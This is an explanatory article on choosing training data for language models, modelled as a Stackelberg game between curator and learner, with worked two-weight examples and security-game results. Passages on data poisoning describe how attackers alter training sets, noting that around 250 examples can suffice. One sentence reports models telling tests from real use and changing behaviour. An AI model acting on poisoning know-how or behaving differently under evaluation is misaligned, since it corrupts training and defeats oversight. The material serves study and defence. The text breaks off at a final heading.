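# Choosing Training Data as a Game Between Curator and Learner

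## How is choosing training data a game?

Data curation is the work of choosing, weighting or editing the examples used to train a machine learning model. The developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write few explicit rules for how a model should behave. They shape most of its behaviour through examples and feedback, so the choice of examples is one of their main tools for making a model safe. Small choices of data can have large effects. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported that its model, Claude, stopped misbehaving on one test after training on a small set of conversations in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. The test was rather different from the training data, since it puts the model itself in a dilemma and lets it act through software tools. The company called the result surprising because the training set contained only chat.

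Results like that are hard to foresee because the curator never sets the model's behaviour directly. The curator picks the data, and a training algorithm then turns the data into a model. Economists have long studied this order of moves in Stackelberg games, where one player (the leader) commits to a move and the other (the follower) sees it and makes the best response. A sensible leader judges each possible move by how the follower will respond.

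In this game the curator leads and the learner, meaning the training process, follows. "Follower" is a mathematical role, and whatever fills it need not have intentions. The learner is a procedure that adjusts numbers until an error score stops falling, and it counts as a player only because its output depends in a regular way on the data the curator chooses. Most research on teaching machines takes the same view, according to *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018). The student runs its algorithm on the data, unaware that somebody designed the lesson. Learners with something like aims of their own need a different analysis.

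### The two objectives

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. Each training example has a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the desired output. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the examples. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya, 2019) sets out the standard problem this way.

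Write x for the curator's choice of data, and S(x) for the response set: all the models that minimize the training loss on x. S(x) may have a great many members, but a training run returns only one. Whatever settles which one is the selection rule φ, so the model that the curator gets is θ = φ(x). The curator has a separate score in mind, the true objective F(θ), which measures what the curator cares about, such as the amount of unsafe behaviour in use. Lower is better. The curator's problem is then:

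choose x to minimize F(θ), where θ = φ(x) is a member of S(x).

Mathematicians call this a bilevel optimization problem, because the outer problem (the curator's) depends on the solution of an inner one (the learner's). Such problems are hard in general, and Zhu and colleagues point out that even simple versions contain very difficult puzzles, such as picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. The game is another way to describe the same problem. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, prefer the game because it makes the order of the moves explicit.

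The game is also not zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain need not be the other's loss. Training loss and F are different quantities, but they often fall together. The curator's difficulty arises when training loss falls but F does not.

No curator can compute F, because it covers how the model will behave with future users and requests, and judging whether an answer did harm can take an expert or a long wait. The curator instead minimizes a proxy objective P that can be measured now. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical case. It starts with a large collection of question-and-response pairs of mixed quality and a much smaller trusted set. The curator gives each pair in the large collection a weight, and the weights must add up to one, which rules out the trivial solution of throwing everything away. Training minimizes the weighted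 loss on the large collection, and the curator tunes the weights to minimize P, the resulting model's loss on the trusted set. The formula doesn't include harm, so harm affects the outcome only through what the trusted examples contain.

Two things can now go wrong: P may differ from F, and the model that training returns may differ from the one the curator expected. A line of bookkeeping separates them. Let θ be the model that training returned and θ̂ the model that the curator expected. Then

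F(θ) − P(θ̂) = [F(θ) − P(θ)] + [P(θ) − P(θ̂)].

The left side is the difference between what the curator got and what the curator expected from the plan. The first bracket is the proxy's error on the model that was actually trained. The second is the error in predicting the learner, measured on the proxy's scale. The curator can check the second error by finishing the training run and measuring P, but can't check the first without measuring F.

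There is good reason to think that the first bracket is often not zero. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* says that the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that pre-deployment evaluations do not always predict real-world behaviour. A press release for the same review, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. If such a model has a low P, that may be partly because it was being tested.

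### A model with two weights

Both failures appear in a model small enough to work out by hand. It takes two numbers as input, multiplies the first by a weight w1 and the second by a weight w2, and adds the results. Its parameters are the pair (w1, w2). The training set has one example, the input (1, 1) with target 1. With squared error as the loss, training minimizes (w1 + w2 − 1)², which is zero whenever w1 + w2 = 1. The response set is therefore a line of models that all fit the example perfectly, including (1, 0), (½, ½), (0, 1) and (−4, 5).

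A model is overparameterized when it has enough adjustable parameters that many different settings of them fit the data equally well. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Xiao and colleagues assume something close to overparameterization for language models in fine-tuning, namely that at least one setting of the parameters fits every training pair without error.

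Suppose that the curator cares about the input (1, 0), for which the right answer is also 1. The model's output there is just w1, so F = (1 − w1)². The models on the line now come apart:

| Weights (w1, w2) | Training loss | F |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 0 | ¼ |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (−4, 5) | 0 | 25 |

To apply these numbers to safety, suppose an output of 1 means the model refuses a request. The first input is 1 if the request is dangerous, and the second is 1 if it contains an alarming word. Both are 1 in the training example. The curator wants the model to refuse a dangerous request without an alarming word, which is the input (1, 0). The output of a model with weights (0, 1) depends only on the second input, so the model doesn't refuse that request.

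Suppose the curator expected (1, 0) and training returned (0, 1). If the proxy is the error on a fresh example of the old kind, with both inputs equal to 1, then P is zero for both models. The curator sees no problem, and the whole loss of 1 is in the first bracket of the equation above. If the curator could measure F and use it as P, the first bracket would be zero and the loss of 1 would be in the second. The model would be just as bad, but the curator would see a test result worse than expected.

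More data of the same sort does not help. A million copies of the training example leave the line of perfect fits unchanged, and so does a new example (2, 2) with target 2. One example with unequal inputs is enough. Adding (1, 0) with target 1 makes the weights (1, 0) the only perfect fit. A real curator does not know which example is missing, so the outcome depends on φ, and the curator must assume that ties in S(x) break favourably, assume that they break badly, or find out how they break.

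### Machine teaching

Researchers had studied a version of the curator's problem in which the leader knows much more. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines the field as finding an optimal training set, given a learning algorithm and a target model. A knowledgeable teacher can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a learner must find a cut-off between 0 and 1, where items below it are white and the rest are black. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a learner given random examples needs on the order of 1,000 of them to get within 0.001 of the cut-off. A learner that can choose its own questions needs about 10, since each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above, whatever precision is required.

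In its basic form the teacher's problem is to

minimize ‖θ − θ\*‖² + η × (number of examples),

where θ\* is the target model, θ is the model that training returns on the teacher's examples, and η sets the price of a longer lesson. This is the curator's problem with one particular F, the squared distance to a known target, and with a charge for effort. The obvious question is why anybody would teach a model they already have. Zhu and colleagues answer with a geologist who can tell the classes of rock apart but cannot put that knowledge straight into a student's head, and so must pick samples to show.

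The right lesson depends on the learner. Zhu and colleagues use the rule y = θ\*x, with a single number, θ\*, for the learner to find. A learner that runs ordinary least squares, which minimizes squared error, can find it from one correct example. A learner that runs ridge regression also pays a penalty of λθ² for large parameters, so it shrinks its estimate towards zero. If θ\* and λ are both 1, the honest example "input 1, answer 1" yields an estimate of ½, and the teacher has to overstate the answer as 2 to make the learner land on 1. If the teacher knows θ\* but is wrong about the penalty, and λ is really 2, that same example yields ⅔.

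Machine teaching thus assumes two things that a safety curator does not have. One is the target. Nobody can write down the parameters of a safe language model, and people can recognize good behaviour only case by case. Zhu and colleagues do allow a looser version in which the teacher scores the student by its error on an evaluation set and needs no θ\*, but this brings back P and the doubts about it. (In one respect a curator needs less than a teacher. With the two-weight model, the single example (1, 0) with target 1 forces w1 to be 1 and leaves w2 free. That would fail as a lesson in the exact weights, yet F is zero for every model that fits.)

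The other assumption is that the teacher knows the learner. The teacher in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) is "almost omnipotent" because it knows the target, the set of models open to the learner, and how the learner will respond to any training data. A developer may well have all the training code and still be unable to say what model it will produce from a new dataset without running it. Zhu and colleagues place teachers on a scale from full knowledge to none. Even a teacher who knows that the learner runs ridge regression, but not the value of λ, cannot teach the target θ\* exactly with any finite set of examples. At the far end of the scale, the teacher can only supply data and observe a score. A curator of data for large models is much nearer to that end, and also needs a training run for each observation.

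### Hostile leaders

The same mathematics describes data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data so that the victim's own training process produces a model that suits the attacker. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, treat the attacker as the teacher and the victim as the student. One of their demonstrations uses 101 yearly records of how many days Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, stayed frozen. A straight line fitted to the records slopes down, a sign of warming, and the attacker wants to alter them so that the slope is no longer negative. If the attacker also wants to keep the sum of the absolute changes small, the best attack alters a single year.

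An attacker who anticipates the learner also needs to change the data less. Using data about 1,600 wines, Mei and Zhu tried to make alcohol look like the only feature associated with quality. Their bilevel attack did this with changes totaling 370 on their scale, while a simple rule that moved each data point separately needed 515. These attackers fully knew the learning algorithm, which Mei and Zhu call a strong assumption, and the learners were simple.

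Neural networks are harder to attack. In Lu and colleagues' formulation, the attacker chooses poisoned examples to maximize the model's loss on a validation set, while the model is trained to minimize its loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. Replacing "maximize" with "minimize" gives the safety curator's problem, with the validation loss as P. The curator is a more powerful leader, though, because it can drop or reweight any example in the dataset, whereas Lu and colleagues' attacker can only add a small share of examples to a dataset that somebody else controls.

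A leader can have defensible reasons to work against the learner. People who do not want others to train on their photographs can make changes too faint to see, so that a model trained on the altered photographs does badly on ordinary ones. Researchers call the altered photographs unlearnable examples. Liu, Wang and Gao (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, treat this as a Stackelberg game and prove that it has an equilibrium if the loss functions are continuous and the parameters stay within fixed bounds. This means there is a best way to alter the photographs, given how the classifier will respond.

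Liu and colleagues' description of the follower is useful beyond poisoning. Neural network training seldom reaches the exact minimum, so they count as a response any model whose training loss is within a margin of the lowest possible. In the two-weight example, this widens the line of perfect fits into a strip. The leader therefore has to account for models outside S(x) too.

### Who moves first

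Another branch of this literature reverses the roles, so that the learner leads and the source of the data follows. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) considers an email provider that commits to a filter and spammers who study it and rewrite their messages to get through. The learner must therefore choose a model that will still work after the data have shifted in response to it. Brückner and Scheffer call this a Stackelberg prediction game. They mention the opposite order, in which the data generator leads, but set it aside because an adversary would hardly disclose the new data before the learner commits to a model. They add that in this order the learner faces only a simple optimization problem. The curator's game has this second order, so the learner's part is routine and the difficulty lies in the curator's choice of data.

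Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, study a game in which the data provider shifts each input to pull the prediction towards a preferred value, with a penalty that grows with the size of the shift. When both sides have squared losses, turning the two levels into a single problem makes it possible to find the leader's best model efficiently, a shortcut that a curator of language model training data doesn't have.

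*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the players' relative speed decides who leads. If one player updates far more often than the other, the fast player will have settled into a best response before the slow one moves again. The slow player can plan on that response, and so leads. In the paper's example, drivers for a ride-sharing service lead even though the company wrote the pricing rule. The service reprices journeys almost at once when supply changes, and drivers have sometimes logged off together, waited for the algorithm to raise fares, and logged back on.

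By this test the curator is normally the leader, since the dataset stays fixed while the training algorithm makes thousands of small updates. The order is less clear when a method adjusts the data during training, as some practical data selectors do. Lu and colleagues tried poisoning with the attacker moving first and with the defender moving first, and found that the order significantly affected the results.

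In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with limited resources commits to a pattern of protection, often a randomized one, and an attacker observes the pattern and then picks a target. The Los Angeles airport and the US Coast Guard have used such models to plan patrols. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI safety teams, as defenders against human attackers, use them to decide which training data and human feedback to audit, where to send scarce reviewers, and which models to deploy for which tasks. Auditing matters partly because attackers need so little poisoned data. The paper cites evidence that around 250 examples can be enough in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, even as models and datasets grow. Randomized checks are appealing because attackers can craft data that slips just under a fixed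 filter's threshold.

This is a research agenda, and Kim and colleagues concede that its payoffs are hard to estimate, especially how much damage each corrupted item would do. They present it as a way to focus on people and institutions "rather than attributing agency to the AI model itself". Their game can be added to the curator's. The curator first commits to an audit policy. An attacker, the only follower with intentions, then decides what to corrupt, and the other follower, the learner, fits whatever data pass the audit.

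## Which model does the curator get when many fit the data?

The curator wants the lowest possible F(θ), where θ is a member of S(x). If S(x) has only one member, this is an ordinary minimization, because each dataset leads to one model with one value of F, and the curator can rank the datasets by that value. If S(x) has several members with different values of F, a dataset no longer has a single score, so "the dataset with the lowest F" is not yet defined. For this reason, *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) puts "min" in quotation marks until it has specified how the follower (here, the learner) settles ties.

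Many applications assume that the learner's response is unique, which avoids the question. Stein and Zemkoho (2026), in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, note that machine learning has made this version of the problem more popular. But the assumption is not safe in machine learning. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Bi-Level Optimization for Learning and Vision from a Unified Perspective*, survey such applications, including the cleaning of training data, and point out that when the inner problem has several solutions, the leader can hardly predict which one the follower will choose.

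Ties do no harm when every model in S(x) has the same F. That would happen if F depended only on the training loss, which is the same for every model in S(x). The curator's difficulty comes from models that have the same training loss but different values of F.

### The best case and the worst case

Either of two conventions completes the problem:

optimistic: min over x of [ min over θ in S(x) of F(θ) ]

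pessimistic: min over x of [ max over θ in S(x) of F(θ) ]

An optimistic curator scores each dataset by the loss of the best model that training could return, and a pessimistic curator scores it by the loss of the worst. Each then picks the dataset with the lowest score. Game theorists call a solution of the optimistic problem a strong Stackelberg equilibrium and a solution of the pessimistic problem a weak Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader in a Stackelberg game usually maximizes a payoff, whereas the curator minimizes a loss, but the idea is the same.

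When the follower is a person, the optimistic convention assumes that they cooperate whenever doing so doesn't worsen their own outcome. A training algorithm doesn't try to help or hurt the curator, so the optimistic value is the best result the curator could get by luck, and the pessimistic value is the worst. Some researchers use a weighted average of the two.

The two-weight model shows how far apart the optimistic and pessimistic values can be. With the single training example (1, 1), target 1, and both weights limited to the range from 0 to 1, S(x) is the segment of models from (1, 0) to (0, 1). F = (1 − w1)² is 0 at the first end and 1 at the second, so the optimistic value is 0 and the pessimistic value is 1. Without limits on the weights, w1 could be any negative number and F could be arbitrarily large, so there would be no worst case.

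A real curator has to do these calculations with the proxy P in place of F. If P is again the error on a fresh example with both inputs equal to 1, it is zero along the whole segment. The optimistic and pessimistic calculations then agree, and both are wrong about (0, 1). Pessimism protects the curator only against differences between models that affect P.

### Why game theorists usually assume the best case

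Optimism may look like the reckless choice, yet it is the standard one in the theory of Stackelberg games. Part of the reason is that the pessimistic problem may have no solution. A small game from Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, illustrates this. The leader plays a or b, the follower plays c or d, and each cell gives the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
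|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader can commit to playing a with some probability and b otherwise. The follower's expected payoff from c equals the probability of a, and the expected payoff from d equals the probability of b. As long as a is less likely than b, the follower plays d, and the leader's expected payoff is 2 plus the probability of a. The leader therefore wants to play a as often as possible without making the follower switch to c.

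When the leader plays *a* exactly half the time, the follower is indifferent between *c* and *d*. The leader gets 2.5 if the follower plays *d*, which is the strong equilibrium, but only 0.5 if the follower plays *c*. A pessimistic leader must therefore play *a* less than half the time, and can expect 2.49 by playing it 49% of the time or 2.499 by playing it 49.9% of the time. A mix closer to one half is always slightly better, so the pessimistic problem has no best choice and the game has no weak equilibrium.

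The usual defence of optimism relies on the same arithmetic. If the leader gives up 0.01, the follower strictly prefers d, so the leader no longer depends on how the follower breaks ties. Korzhyk and colleagues conclude that the tie-breaking assumption is needed only to make the optimal solution well defined.

*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) gives the general result for games in which each player has a finite list of moves and the leader can commit to a random mix of its own. The leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single number in generic games. If the payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the chance of getting a non-generic game would be zero. In almost every such game, then, the leader can get as close as desired to the optimistic payoff, even if the follower breaks every tie against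 the leader.

The curator in the two-weight example has a move of this kind. Suppose the curator gives a weight t to the extra example (1, 0) with target 1, and the remaining weight, 1 − t, to the original example. Training minimizes

(1 − t)(w1 + w2 − 1)² + t(w1 − 1)².

If t is zero, every point on the segment fits. If t is strictly between 0 and 1, only (1, 0) brings both terms to zero, so training must return the model the curator wants. Even a weight of one in a million is enough, at least if training finds the exact minimum.

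Computation also favours optimism. Pujara and Sinha explain that, if the follower's problem is well behaved, an optimistic problem can often become a single optimization over both players' variables. The pessimistic problem resists this, because finding the worst response adds a third level. (Stein and Zemkoho have recently found a single-level form for a class of pessimistic problems, which suggests that the difference in difficulty may be smaller than it seemed.)

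### When no dataset is the best cautious choice

The pessimistic curator in the last example has a solution, since every t between 0 and 1 brings the worst case down to zero. Now suppose an expert has to write the extra example, or it makes the model slightly worse at something else, so the curator minimizes F + t instead. The worst case is then 1 when t is zero and t when t is positive. The curator can bring this total as close to zero as desired by making t smaller, but the problem no longer has a solution, because the total jumps to 1 at t = 0.

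Stein and Zemkoho give a simple example of this. The leader picks a number x between −½ and 1, and the follower picks y between 0 and 1 to minimize xy. The leader wants x + y to be small. If x is negative, the follower picks y = 1. If x is positive, the follower picks y = 0, and if x is zero, any y will do. The leader's worst-case total is therefore x + 1 when x is negative or zero, and x when x is positive. The leader can bring this total as close to zero as it likes by picking a small positive x, but can't reach zero, because at x = 0 the follower might pick y = 1. An optimistic leader picks x = 0 and assumes the follower will pick y = 0.

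In Pujara and Sinha's version of the existence theorems, an optimistic solution exists if the functions are smooth enough, the set of allowed choices is closed and bounded, at least one choice is feasible, and a technical condition on the constraints holds. For a pessimistic solution, the response set must also be lower semicontinuous, which roughly means that every response available at x has close counterparts among the responses to all nearby choices. The priced example breaks this condition at t = 0, because (0, 1) is a possible response there, but the only response for every small positive t is (1, 0).

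The problem doesn't arise if the curator either includes or drops each example in a finite pool. There are then finitely many possible datasets, so one of them must have the lowest worst case, as long as the worst cases are finite. Continuous weights can let the curator keep improving a choice forever. Even then, a cautious curator can settle for a dataset very close to the limit. Whether that is wise depends on how precisely the learner minimizes its loss.

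### The trouble with very small nudges

Von Stengel and Zamir's result concerns the payoff a leader can approach, while Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, study the strategy itself. They call a strong equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response to the same leader strategy that leaves the leader worse off. In the game with moves a, b, c and d, the leader's optimal half-and-half mix is unstable, and the leader's payoff differs by 2 between the good and bad responses.

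Bulinski and colleagues prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random, then with probability one the leader has a single optimal strategy, which is stable exactly when it involves no randomizing. If only the leader's payoffs are drawn at random, an optimal strategy that involves randomizing is still always unstable, but one without randomizing may be unstable too.

The small game shows why. A leader with a unique optimal mix has pushed it as far as possible before the follower would switch, so the follower is indifferent between two responses. The mix is stable only if both responses give the leader exactly the same payoff, which happens only by coincidence. The gap between the two payoffs is usually not trivial. When the leader's payoffs are random numbers between −W and W, the probability that the optimum is a mix with a gap of at most Δ is no more than a constant times Δ/W, for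 large W.

A leader can move away from the point where the follower is indifferent, as the 49% strategy does, but a very small move leaves the follower almost indifferent. Bulinski and colleagues warn that a follower who makes slightly imperfect choices can then seriously harm the leader. Their theorems cover finite games with random payoffs, and training is not such a game. The warning still applies to curators, because training rarely reaches the exact minimum.

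In the two-weight example, suppose training may stop at any model whose loss is within δ of the minimum. The unwanted model (0, 1) fits the original example perfectly and has an error of 1 on the extra example, so its loss is t, the extra example's weight. If t is no larger than δ, training can stop there, and the curator's nudge has achieved nothing. For larger t, the highest F among the models that training might return is exactly δ/t. With δ = 0.01, t = 0.001 gives no protection, t = 0.1 keeps F to at most 0.1, and t = 0.5 keeps it to at most 0.02.

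Allowing for imperfect training also gives a solution to the problem that had none. If the extra example gets a share t of the weight, which adds t to the total, the worst total is t + δ/t when t exceeds δ. This is lowest when t is the square root of δ. For δ = 0.01, the curator should give the example a tenth of the weight, and the total will be at most 0.2. That is much worse than the limit of zero in the exact problem, but the curator can count on it. Robust versions of the Stackelberg equilibrium include a margin of this kind.

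### Leaders who cannot nudge at all

So far the leader could always make a small change that favoured the right response. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, show that this can fail when the leader's moves come in bundles. In one example, a defender's single patrol can protect either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone. An attacker who sees how the patrol divides its time gains 1, 2, 3 or 4 by hitting the corresponding target when it is unprotected, and loses 1, 2, 3 or 8 when it is protected. Catching the attacker is worth 100 to the defender at target 2, 30 at target 4, and very little at targets 1 and 3.

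The attacker's expected gains at targets 1, 2 and 3 always stand in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, because the patrol covers all three or none. When the gains are positive the attacker prefers target 3, and when they are negative the attacker prefers target 1, where the loss is smallest. Target 2 is attractive only when all three are exactly level:

| Share of time on targets 1–3 | Attacker's best target | Defender's expected payoff |
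|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | 3 | Below 0 |
| Exactly ½ | 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 50 or 0 |
| Between ½ and 9/14 | 1 | Between 0 and about 0.29 |
| Above 9/14 | 4 | Below about 8.79 |

In the strong equilibrium, the defender divides the time equally and expects a payoff of 50. Nearby strategies give the defender far less, because shifting time in either direction leads the attacker to choose target 1 or target 3. The defender does much better by spending slightly more than 9/14 of the time on the first three targets, which makes the attacker clearly prefer target 4.

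Guo and colleagues use this reasoning to define a third solution concept, the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium. A strategy's utility guarantee is the best payoff the leader can secure by playing something arbitrarily close to it, assuming ties break against the leader. The inducible equilibrium is the strategy with the highest guarantee. Unlike the weak equilibrium, it always exists, and it does not depend on responses that the leader cannot bring about. In the patrol example, its value is about 8.79.

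The strong and inducible equilibria coincide when the patrol may skip any target on its route, provided that it covers the desired target at least some of the time. The defender could then protect target 2 slightly less than its neighbours, and the attacker would choose it. The leader must be able to change the appeal of one response without changing the appeal of the others by the same amount.

Guo and colleagues measured how often this matters by generating 50 random games in each of ten settings, with 400 to 800 targets. In 18% to 38% of the games, depending on the setting, the strong equilibrium's value was higher than anything the defender could secure by playing near that strategy. The strategy was worse than the inducible one in only 4% to 14% of games, so in most cases of overoptimism the strategy was sound and only its predicted value was too high. The set-up probably contributed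 to these rates, because payoffs were whole numbers between −5 and 5, and identical payoffs must have been common among hundreds of targets.

The patrol example also depends on a coincidence. If the attacker's prize at target 2 were 2.1 instead of 2, target 2 would be the unique favourite near the equal division, and the defender could get nearly 50. If the prize were 1.9, target 2 would never be the favourite, and even an optimist would not count on the attacker choosing it. So the example is one of the rare exceptions that von Stengel and Zamir's result allows for, not a contradiction of it, and someone who favours optimism could fairly ask why a curator should worry about such exceptions.

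### Ties by construction

When a learner is overparameterized, small changes to the data do not remove ties among the models that fit it perfectly. Each example that a model must fit exactly puts one equation on its parameters. The two-weight model has two unknowns and one equation, so its perfect fits form a line. Changing the target from 1 to 1.03 moves the line, and changing the input from (1, 1) to (1, 1.1) tilts it, but neither change reduces it to a point. If a linear model with 1,000 parameters can fit 100 examples exactly, its perfect fits extend in at least 900 independent directions, whatever the precise numbers in the data. Neural networks are not linear, but they should have similar ties when unknowns far outnumber equations.

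The genericity argument changes each entry in the follower's payoff table independently. For a learner, that would mean raising one model's loss without changing the losses of nearby models. In general, no change to the data can do this, because every model's loss comes from the same formula. A penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression, does give the tied models different losses. In the two-weight example, a very small penalty selects a model close to (½, ½), where F is ¼. The response is then unique, but it is not the one the curator wanted. Even without a penalty, a training algorithm usually has an implicit bias towards some of the equally good fits, so φ need not match either convention.

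Whether the curator can steer the learner depends on the pool of available examples. The training loss is a weighted sum of the losses on individual examples. If two models have the same loss on every example in the pool, their training losses are equal under every weighting, so the curator can't make the learner prefer one by changing the weights. Guo and colleagues deal with the equivalent case in security games, where two targets are worth the same to the attacker whatever the defender does. They treat such targets as a single response and assign it the payoff of whichever target is worse for the defender.

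Suppose the two inputs are equal in every example in the curator's pool, so every dangerous request contains an alarming word and no harmless one does. Then all models on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) tie on all the data, and the worst case is 1 for every dataset the curator could assemble. The curator is in the same position as the defender whose patrol covers three targets or none.

For linear models, a simple test of whether a pool contains what is needed is to check whether the input that matters is a linear combination of training inputs. If it is, every perfect fit gives the same output on it. The original example leaves the output on (1, 0) open because (1, 0) is not a multiple of (1, 1). Adding the input (2, 1) with target 2 would settle it, because (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0), so the output on (1, 0) must be 2 − 1 = 1. The added example does not have to be the case the curator is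 worried about, but it must separate the two features. Nobody has such a clean test for language models, and the curator may not know which two features the data do not separate.

A pool can also contain an example that separates the models in the wrong direction, so that the curator can induce the bad model but not the good one. Suppose the only extra example is (1, 0) with target 0, a dangerous request wrongly labelled as safe to answer. The bad model, (0, 1), fits both examples, while the good model, (1, 0), fits only the first. With no weight on the mislabelled example, the two models tie, so an optimistic curator would drop it and expect an F of 0. Any positive weight makes the bad model the only perfect fit, with an F of 1.

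If an overparameterized model can fit every training pair without error, as Xiao and colleagues assume, the lowest possible training loss is zero under any weighting, and S(x) consists of all the models that perfectly fit every example with a positive weight. S(x) can therefore change only when the curator adds or removes an example, so doubling an example's weight has no effect on it. If changing the positive weights improves a model in practice, the improvement must come through φ or from training that stops before reaching the minimum.

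Taken literally, both conventions lead to poor choices of data. Each added example can only remove models from S(x), so it can never lower the best case. An optimistic curator therefore has no reason to choose more than the single example (0, 0) with target 0, because every two-weight model fits it and the ideal model is among the possible responses. A pessimistic curator does have a reason to add data, because each example that removes bad models can lower the worst case. But this curator has no reason to leave out the mislabelled example, since the worst case is 1 with or without it. If the learner had been returning (½, ½), adding that example would raise F from ¼ to 1.

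## What decides among equally good fits in an actual training run?

Real training uses gradient descent, which starts from some setting of the parameters and repeatedly changes them in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. When many models fit the data perfectly, training ends at whichever one gradient descent reaches. The algorithm never computes F, so it follows neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic convention.

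In the two-weight model with the single example (1, 1), target 1, both weights affect the output equally, so each step changes both by the same amount. The difference between them stays fixed throughout training, and three starting points lead to three different models:

| Starting weights | Final weights | F |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (½, ½) | ¼ |
| (−½, ½) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (½, −½) | (1, 0) | 0 |

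All three starting models output 0 on the training example, so the three runs have the same training loss at every step. The loss curves would not show that one run was heading for the ideal model and another for the model that ignores danger.

*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) proves the general rule behind the table. If the training loss is a convex quadratic, shaped like a bowl or a trough, gradient descent with a suitable step size ends at the minimizer closest to its starting point. A run that starts with all weights at zero therefore finds the perfect fit with the smallest weights, called the minimum-norm solution. Here that is (½, ½), which a very small penalty on large weights would also select. This preference for small weights is called an implicit bias because the training loss doesn't include it. Researchers are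 still working out what rule applies to neural networks, whose losses have more complicated shapes.

The training algorithm also affects which fit is reached. If the step size for w1 is three times the step size for w2, training from (0, 0) ends at (¾, ¼), where F is 1/16 instead of ¼. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three image tasks in sequence, starting from identical weights but using different algorithms. Networks trained with Shampoo, an algorithm that accounts for how the parameters interact, had more compact internal representations and forgot less of the earlier tasks than networks trained with two common alternatives. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, reports that the algorithm can affect which function a network learns even when the test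 errors are statistically indistinguishable.

### How much the random seed matters

New networks usually start from random weights. A number called the seed fixes those weights and often the order of the training examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested how much the seed matters in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. 80 times for each mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's last attention layer and output layer new random weights, then trained it further on that mixture.

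When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score for random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. A model three times as large was already consistent at 10%. For the smaller models at 10%, the data determined only the odds of getting a model that could answer in the right format.

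Other results suggest that the seed matters less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that models with different seeds gave to the next piece of text. The models diverged sharply early in training. Larger ones later became more alike again, but the smallest never did. Average benchmark scores can also be stable across seeds. For models of 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters trained on randomly selected data, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports spreads of 0.03 to 0.56 points across training seeds, on scores of around 60.

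But averages are weak evidence about any one behaviour. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel also found that models agreed later in training and less reliably on rare words than on common ones. A curator should expect runs to differ more on unusual requests than a benchmark average suggests.

### Stopping before the tie is broken

With a small weight t, the extra example, (1, 0) with target 1, breaks the tie only if training runs for long enough. Starting from (0, 0), the parameters first move quickly to near (½, ½), then slowly along the old line of perfect fits towards (1, 0), because the pull in that direction is proportional to t.

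With a step size of ¼ and t = 0.01, the model takes about 280 steps to get halfway from (½, ½) to (1, 0). With t = 0.001, it takes about 2,800. The number of steps grows roughly as 1/t, so a curator who gives the extra example a tenth of the weight must train about ten times longer. If training stops after 100 steps with t = 0.001, F is still about 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 the curator would have had without the example.

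Weights that would have no effect on the final model can also matter if training stops early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. With equal weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only around step 183. With larger weights on the rare digits, performance was balanced by about step 70.

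In their simplified model of such a network, both kinds of training end with the same outputs. The time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the product of its strength in the data and its effective weight. Doubling an example's weight can therefore change the model a curator gets without changing S(x), because the weights alter the order in which the network learns distinctions, and the stopping time determines how much of that order is still visible in the model.

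### Selection maps

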